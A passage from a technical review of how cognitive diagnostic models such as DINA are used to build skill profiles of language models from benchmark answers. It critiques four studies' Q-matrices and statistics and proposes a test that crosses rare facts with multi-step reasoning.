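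As a check, Kuang and colleagues looked at two concepts that, according to their method, Claude 3.5 had not mastered, and found that it had answered all six questions on them wrong. But the diagnosis was based on those same six answers, so it was almost certain to match them. Five auditing experts mostly agreed on what the questions tested, which supports the question labels. The method also reproduced 94% of the answers, compared with 71% and 75% for two rival methods, but it had been fitted to those answers, and a flexible method can reproduce such answers by fitting noise.

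All 70 concepts are topics. The models also had to reply with only a letter, within 64 tokens, which left little room for written working. A model that failed a question on investment decisions may not have known the rule, or may have been unable to do the calculation without writing out the steps.

### Twenty-eight kinds of mathematics

Liu and colleagues developed their method because ordinary ones can't handle so many profiles. They applied DINA to the hardest level of MATH, starting with 4,491 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and their answers to 1,324 problems. They then removed every model and problem with less than 5% correct, which left 2,765 models and 903 problems.

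The researchers built the first version of the Q-matrix from text. A language model converted each problem and its worked solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. A clustering program then sorted problems with similar embeddings into 28 groups, with a heavy penalty for mixing MATH's seven official subjects. Gemini 3 Pro named the skill that each group seemed to require, such as "vector operations", "conic sections" or "word problem with percentage", and the researchers checked the names against the words typical of each group. At this stage the Q-matrix assigned one skill to each problem.

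The models' answers could then change the Q-matrix. Liu and colleagues gave each entry a 90% prior probability of being right, then estimated the entries, the models' skills, and the slip and guess rates together. Some labels stayed the same, such as the complex-number label on the sum i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵. A problem about the shortest distance from a point to a parabola was first labeled "range of functions" and gained "solve equations". Another, about two quadratic equations with a common root, lost its complex-number label and gained both "range of functions" and "solve equations". That change makes sense because the solution mainly involves manipulating equations.

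Other changes are less convincing. Based on the answers, the label "game theory with integers" was added to several problems that have nothing to do with games. The researchers interpret the label as strategic thinking on two of these problems, because a clever shortcut helps, but call it noise on two others, including the sum of the odd numbers between 500 and 700. "Solve equations" was added to more than a dozen of the 45 published example problems, on subjects from dice to vectors, and may have become a stand-in for general mathematical strength.

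The program could easily overrule the original labels. On average, models with all the listed skills solved a problem 53% of the time, and other models 15%. When the program considers adding a second skill to a problem, each failure by a model that has only the first skill multiplies the odds that the second is required by 0.85/0.47, or about 1.8. Four such failures multiply the odds by more than ten, which is enough to overcome a prior of nine to one against the second skill if no model lacking it solved the problem.

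Those two rates also suggest that the list of skills is incomplete. Models credited with every skill a problem requires still failed 47% of the time. MATH problems have written answers, so luck should explain little of the 15% success rate among models that lacked a required skill. Those models may have used methods that the Q-matrix omits, or remembered the problems, which have been public since 2021.

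In these profiles, Qwen models were strong in almost every skill, with average mastery between about 0.55 and 0.75. DeepSeek models were more uneven, at 0.58 for common divisors and multiples but 0.20 for vectors. Ranking models by average mastery gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy (a correlation of 0.96), so any new information has to come from how a model's mastery varies across skills.

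Models descended from Llama 2 solved 28.5% of the problems, while those descended from its successors, the Llama 3 series, solved between 12% and 16%. This difference looks like a product of the filtering. Llama 2 was weak at mathematics, so the 5% cut-off probably removed most of its descendants and kept a few exceptional ones.

The method works well in simulations. With 30 skills, 1,000 items, 3,000 test takers, and slip and guess rates of 30%, it classified 98% of individual skills correctly and got the whole profile right for 61% of test takers. But the simulated answers followed the DINA model, and real answers may not. The proof that the method finds the right Q-matrix as data accumulate also assumes that every possible profile occurs among the test takers. The study had 2,765 models, far too few to cover the roughly 268 million profiles possible with 28 skills.

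### A hundred skills from five benchmarks

*SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies, with 3,811 models and 9,523 questions. The questions come from MATH, GPQA, BBH (puzzles and other reasoning tasks), MuSR (reasoning about short stories, such as finding the suspect in a murder) and IFEval (following instructions, such as a word limit). GPT-4o-mini read each question without its solution and listed the skills needed to answer it. This produced 13,276 different phrases, which a clustering program grouped by wording into 100 skills.

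Mastery of each skill is a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. The chance that model *p* answers item *i* correctly is

*P* = σ(*f*(*a*ᵢ(**θ**ₚ − **d**ᵢ) ∘ **q**ᵢ)).

Here **θ**ₚ lists the model's mastery of each of the 100 skills, **d**ᵢ lists the item's difficulty on each skill, and *a*ᵢ is the item's discrimination. Multiplying by **q**ᵢ, the item's row in the Q-matrix, sets the values for skills the item doesn't require to zero. A small neural network, *f*, combines the remaining values, and σ turns the result into a probability. The network is constrained so that more mastery never lowers the predicted chance of success. Another part of the system estimates difficulty and discrimination from the item's text, so the system can make predictions about items that no model has answered.

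The profiles are very stable. When Arda and colleagues retrained the system from five random starting points, the estimates for each skill correlated at 0.96 on average. For IRTNet, a rival model with unnamed abilities, the correlation was about zero, and rotating one set of results to match the other raised it to 0.43 at best. The fixed Q-matrix explains this stability because it ties each skill estimate to the same questions in every run, whether or not the skill labels are correct.

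To check the labels, three annotators with master's degrees in engineering judged whether 780 questions needed the skills assigned to them. They agreed fairly well with one another (a kappa of about 0.71), and a majority accepted 83.6% of the assignments. They were not asked whether a question needed skills that its labels left out.

The evidence from prediction is mixed. Within each model, mastery correlated at 0.73 with accuracy on new questions for the same skills, but this could happen if the questions for some skills were easier for every model. On new questions, SkillEval ranked right answers above wrong ones 72% of the time, compared with 75% for IRTNet and 50% for chance. Arda and colleagues regard the lower figure as an acceptable trade-off for named skills. SkillEval was better at predicting a model's score on each benchmark, with a correlation of 0.977 for MATH compared with IRTNet's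 0.852.

In a further test, the profiles added little to predictions of individual answers. Arda and colleagues tested the system on 200 models that were not in its training data. With no information about a model, the system ranked a question the model got right above one it got wrong 68% of the time. With 7,618 of the model's answers, it did so 69% of the time. Almost all of its success came from estimating how hard each question is for models in general.

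The profiles were more useful for choosing which model should answer each question. This gave 65.7% correct answers, compared with 61.6% for always using the strongest single model. But much of this gain is possible without skill profiles. The top model by single-ability IRT beat the strongest single model on MATH and GPQA and lost to it on the other three benchmarks. Choosing between these two models by benchmark would give about 64.1%, although this requires already knowing which one does better on each.

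### Topics or kinds of thinking?

A fourth study had the same goal as Kuang and colleagues' but in medicine. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained evaluation of large language models in medicine*, tested 41 models on 2,809 examination questions that experts had assigned to 22 specialties. Its skill list can be compared with the other three:

| Study | Skills | Source of the list | Examples |
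|---|---|---|---|
| Kuang and colleagues | 70 | Examination outline | Leases, working capital management |
| Zheng and colleagues | 22 | Experts' specialty labels | Cardiology, radiology |
| Liu and colleagues | 28 | Clusters of similar problems | Conic sections, vector operations |
| Arda and colleagues | 100 | Phrases from a language model | Quadratic formula, word count constraints |

The first two lists contain only subjects, and the third contains mathematical topics with a few techniques. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave skills such as clinical reasoning to future work. Their profiles also differ surprisingly little between models. The weakest model had mastered 17 specialties, while most of the others had mastered 20. No model had mastered liver disorders, not even OpenAI's o1, which answered 91% of all questions correctly. When every model fails the same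 specialty, the Q-matrix or the method may be at fault.

SkillEval comes closest to naming kinds of thinking. It instructed GPT-4o-mini to write labels that combine a cognitive process with a subject, as in "applying Gauss's law to cylindrical charge distributions", and prohibited general labels, including "logical reasoning", "mathematical reasoning" and "scientific knowledge". This rule keeps the labels informative, but it means that no skill could represent reasoning or knowledge across subjects.

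Merging the phrases by their wording then grouped questions about similar things. BBH supplies 1,836 of the 1,880 questions under "truthfulness of nested statements", and IFEval supplies 414 of the 418 under "word count constraints". A few skills describe processes, such as keeping track of a sequence of events, but even these could reflect one type of puzzle.

Arda and colleagues tested for this in an appendix. For each of 41 skills, they measured how strongly models' mastery of it correlated with their accuracy on new questions, after removing what other scores could predict. They repeated two of these calculations with the skill labels shuffled within each benchmark.

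| Scores taken into account | Remaining correlation | With shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy on each of the 5 benchmarks | 0.135 | −0.02 |
| Accuracy on each of 38 subtasks | 0.021 | Not reported |

The skills add some information to benchmark scores, but almost none to scores on subtasks, the categories into which benchmark makers had already sorted their questions. Some skills had as few as ten new questions, so random error probably hides part of any real relationship. Still, the simplest reading is that SkillEval mostly rediscovered those categories.

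General skills should also carry over to new benchmarks. When Arda and colleagues trained the system without MuSR and IFEval, its predictions on those two benchmarks were no better than chance. Missing skills can't fully explain this, because 77% of the IFEval questions required only skills that appeared in the training data. The system may also have misjudged how difficult the unfamiliar questions were.

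### Labels that depend on what the labeller sees

A question's text often reveals its subject but not the steps needed to answer it. To test whether this affects the labels, Arda and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini relabel 2,470 questions, once from the question alone and once with a worked solution. The two sets of labels overlapped by 0.37 on a scale where 1 means identical wording, compared with 0.73 for two runs without solutions. A second language model showed no overall preference for either set. The skills listed therefore depend heavily on whether the labeller sees a worked solution.

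Liu and colleagues included solutions from the start, which should help. But a written solution shows only one route to the answer.

### Thousands of test takers, far fewer origins

Most of the related models on public leaderboards are fine-tuned versions, which are existing models trained a little further. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) treats any two models with a common ancestor as dependent. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) puts a fine-tuned model in a separate family from the original, because the effect of fine-tuning is hard to predict. Both choices can be reasonable, since a fine-tuned model may behave differently from the original and still share most of its gaps.

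For a cognitive diagnostic model, relatives make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose 3,000 models descend from 30 originals, with 100 in each family, and the answers of relatives correlate at 0.5. For estimating how many models can solve a question, they are worth only

3,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 59

independent models. In Liu and colleagues' study, four failures could be enough to change a label, and four copies of one model could supply them.

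The patterns also differ between model families. Arda and colleagues looked for pairs of skills where models with the rarer skill usually have the more common one too. They repeated the search within each of five large families, and any two families shared between 9% and 31% of their pairs. A structure estimated from all the models therefore depends partly on which families have the most models.

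Another problem is that leaderboard data come mainly from older open models. The strongest one in SkillEval's data answered only 37.5% of the new MATH questions. GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model, reached 81% with thinking in Ma and Hewitt's tests, although their set may have been easier. Skills estimated from models that usually fail may not explain the remaining mistakes of models that usually succeed, and a model that answers everything correctly will appear to have every skill.

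### When knowing both parts isn't enough

A topic label doesn't show why a model failed. A question on leases may require both knowing an accounting rule and doing a calculation, but the Q-matrix has only one entry for it, "leases". Splitting that entry in two helps only if some other questions require just the rule and others just the calculation, as the previous section explained.

Even then, combining the two may be a skill of its own. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a student who can interpret a heart trace and knows the drug treatments, but fails a question that needs both. They conclude that the student struggles with integration. Under DINA, this would count as a slip unless the Q-matrix had a third column for integration. That column could be important for language models, because a model can fail to recall a fact in the middle of a problem even when it would give the fact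 correctly if asked directly.

SkillEval includes one example of a question that seems to need two skills. The question is about people trading books, and the skills are following a sequence of events and tracking who holds what. Models with both skills solved it 74% of the time, models with only one solved it 33% or 22% of the time, depending on which skill they had, and models with neither solved it 10% of the time. This is roughly the pattern that DINA predicts. But models with both skills are probably stronger in general, which could produce similar figures.

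### Crossing facts with steps

A test built to separate recall from reasoning could vary the two independently. Half of the questions would depend on a rare fact and half on one that nearly every model knows. Within each half, some would ask for the fact directly and others would require many further steps. In this illustration, F stands for knowing rare facts and R for completing a long derivation:

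| Type | Example | Answer | F | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common fact, few steps | In which year did the First World War begin? | 1914 | 0 | 0 |
| Rare fact, few steps | In which year did the Habsburgs and the Ottomans sign the Peace of Zsitvatorok? | 1606 | 1 | 0 |
| Common fact, many steps | A lift starts on floor 0 and repeats one cycle, up five floors and then down two. On which upward trip does it first reach the floor whose number is the year the First World War began? | 638 | 0 | 1 |
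| Rare fact, many steps | The same puzzle, with the year of the Peace of Zsitvatorok | 535 | 1 | 1 |

With enough questions of each type, the test would meet the conditions for DINA to work. The first type is a check, because a model that fails it probably has trouble with the instructions or the answer format. All four types use the same subject and ask for a number, so the effects of subject or format can't be mistaken for a skill.

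Suppose a model answers 60% of the direct questions about rare facts and 70% of the puzzles with common facts. If recall and reasoning work independently, it should solve about 42% of the puzzles with rare facts. A score of 25% would suggest that the model also has trouble combining the two. With 100 questions of each type, the margin of error on a score of 42% is about ten points, so the test could detect this 17-point gap. Shang and colleagues' version of DINA, which allows partial mastery, would suit such data best.

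The researchers should set the question labels before testing any model. They could define a rare fact by how seldom it appears in a large collection of text, and count steps from several people's solutions instead of one. If they later changed the Q-matrix because of the models' answers, they would have to test the change on new questions. They should choose a few recent models from each family, and check predictions on whole families they had held back.

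Finally, they could change a model in a known way and check whether the expected part of its skill profile changes. SkillEval is a rough precedent. Arda and colleagues compared 81 models with versions that developers had trained to follow instructions. Estimated mastery rose by 0.126 on average for the IFEval skills, and most other skills changed little. In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) intervened more directly by disabling the parameters most important to each of ten abilities and measuring the effect on ten benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks depended on several abilities, and benchmarks with similar labels depended on different combinations of them.

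For the crossed test, the researchers could write down predictions like these in advance:

| Change | Rare fact, few steps | Common fact, many steps | Rare fact, many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the fact in the question | Not useful, since it gives the answer | Little change | Rises to about the score for common facts |
| Train the model on the rare facts | Rises | Little change | Rises |
| Switch off thinking | May fall somewhat | Falls sharply | Falls sharply |

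Stating the fact is the cleanest of the three, because thinking also helps models remember. It should raise a model's estimated F and leave R unchanged. If R also rose, the profile would be wrong, because the model was given a fact and not a better way of reasoning.

The puzzles would also have to be of an unfamiliar kind, or the profile could record a remembered method as reasoning.
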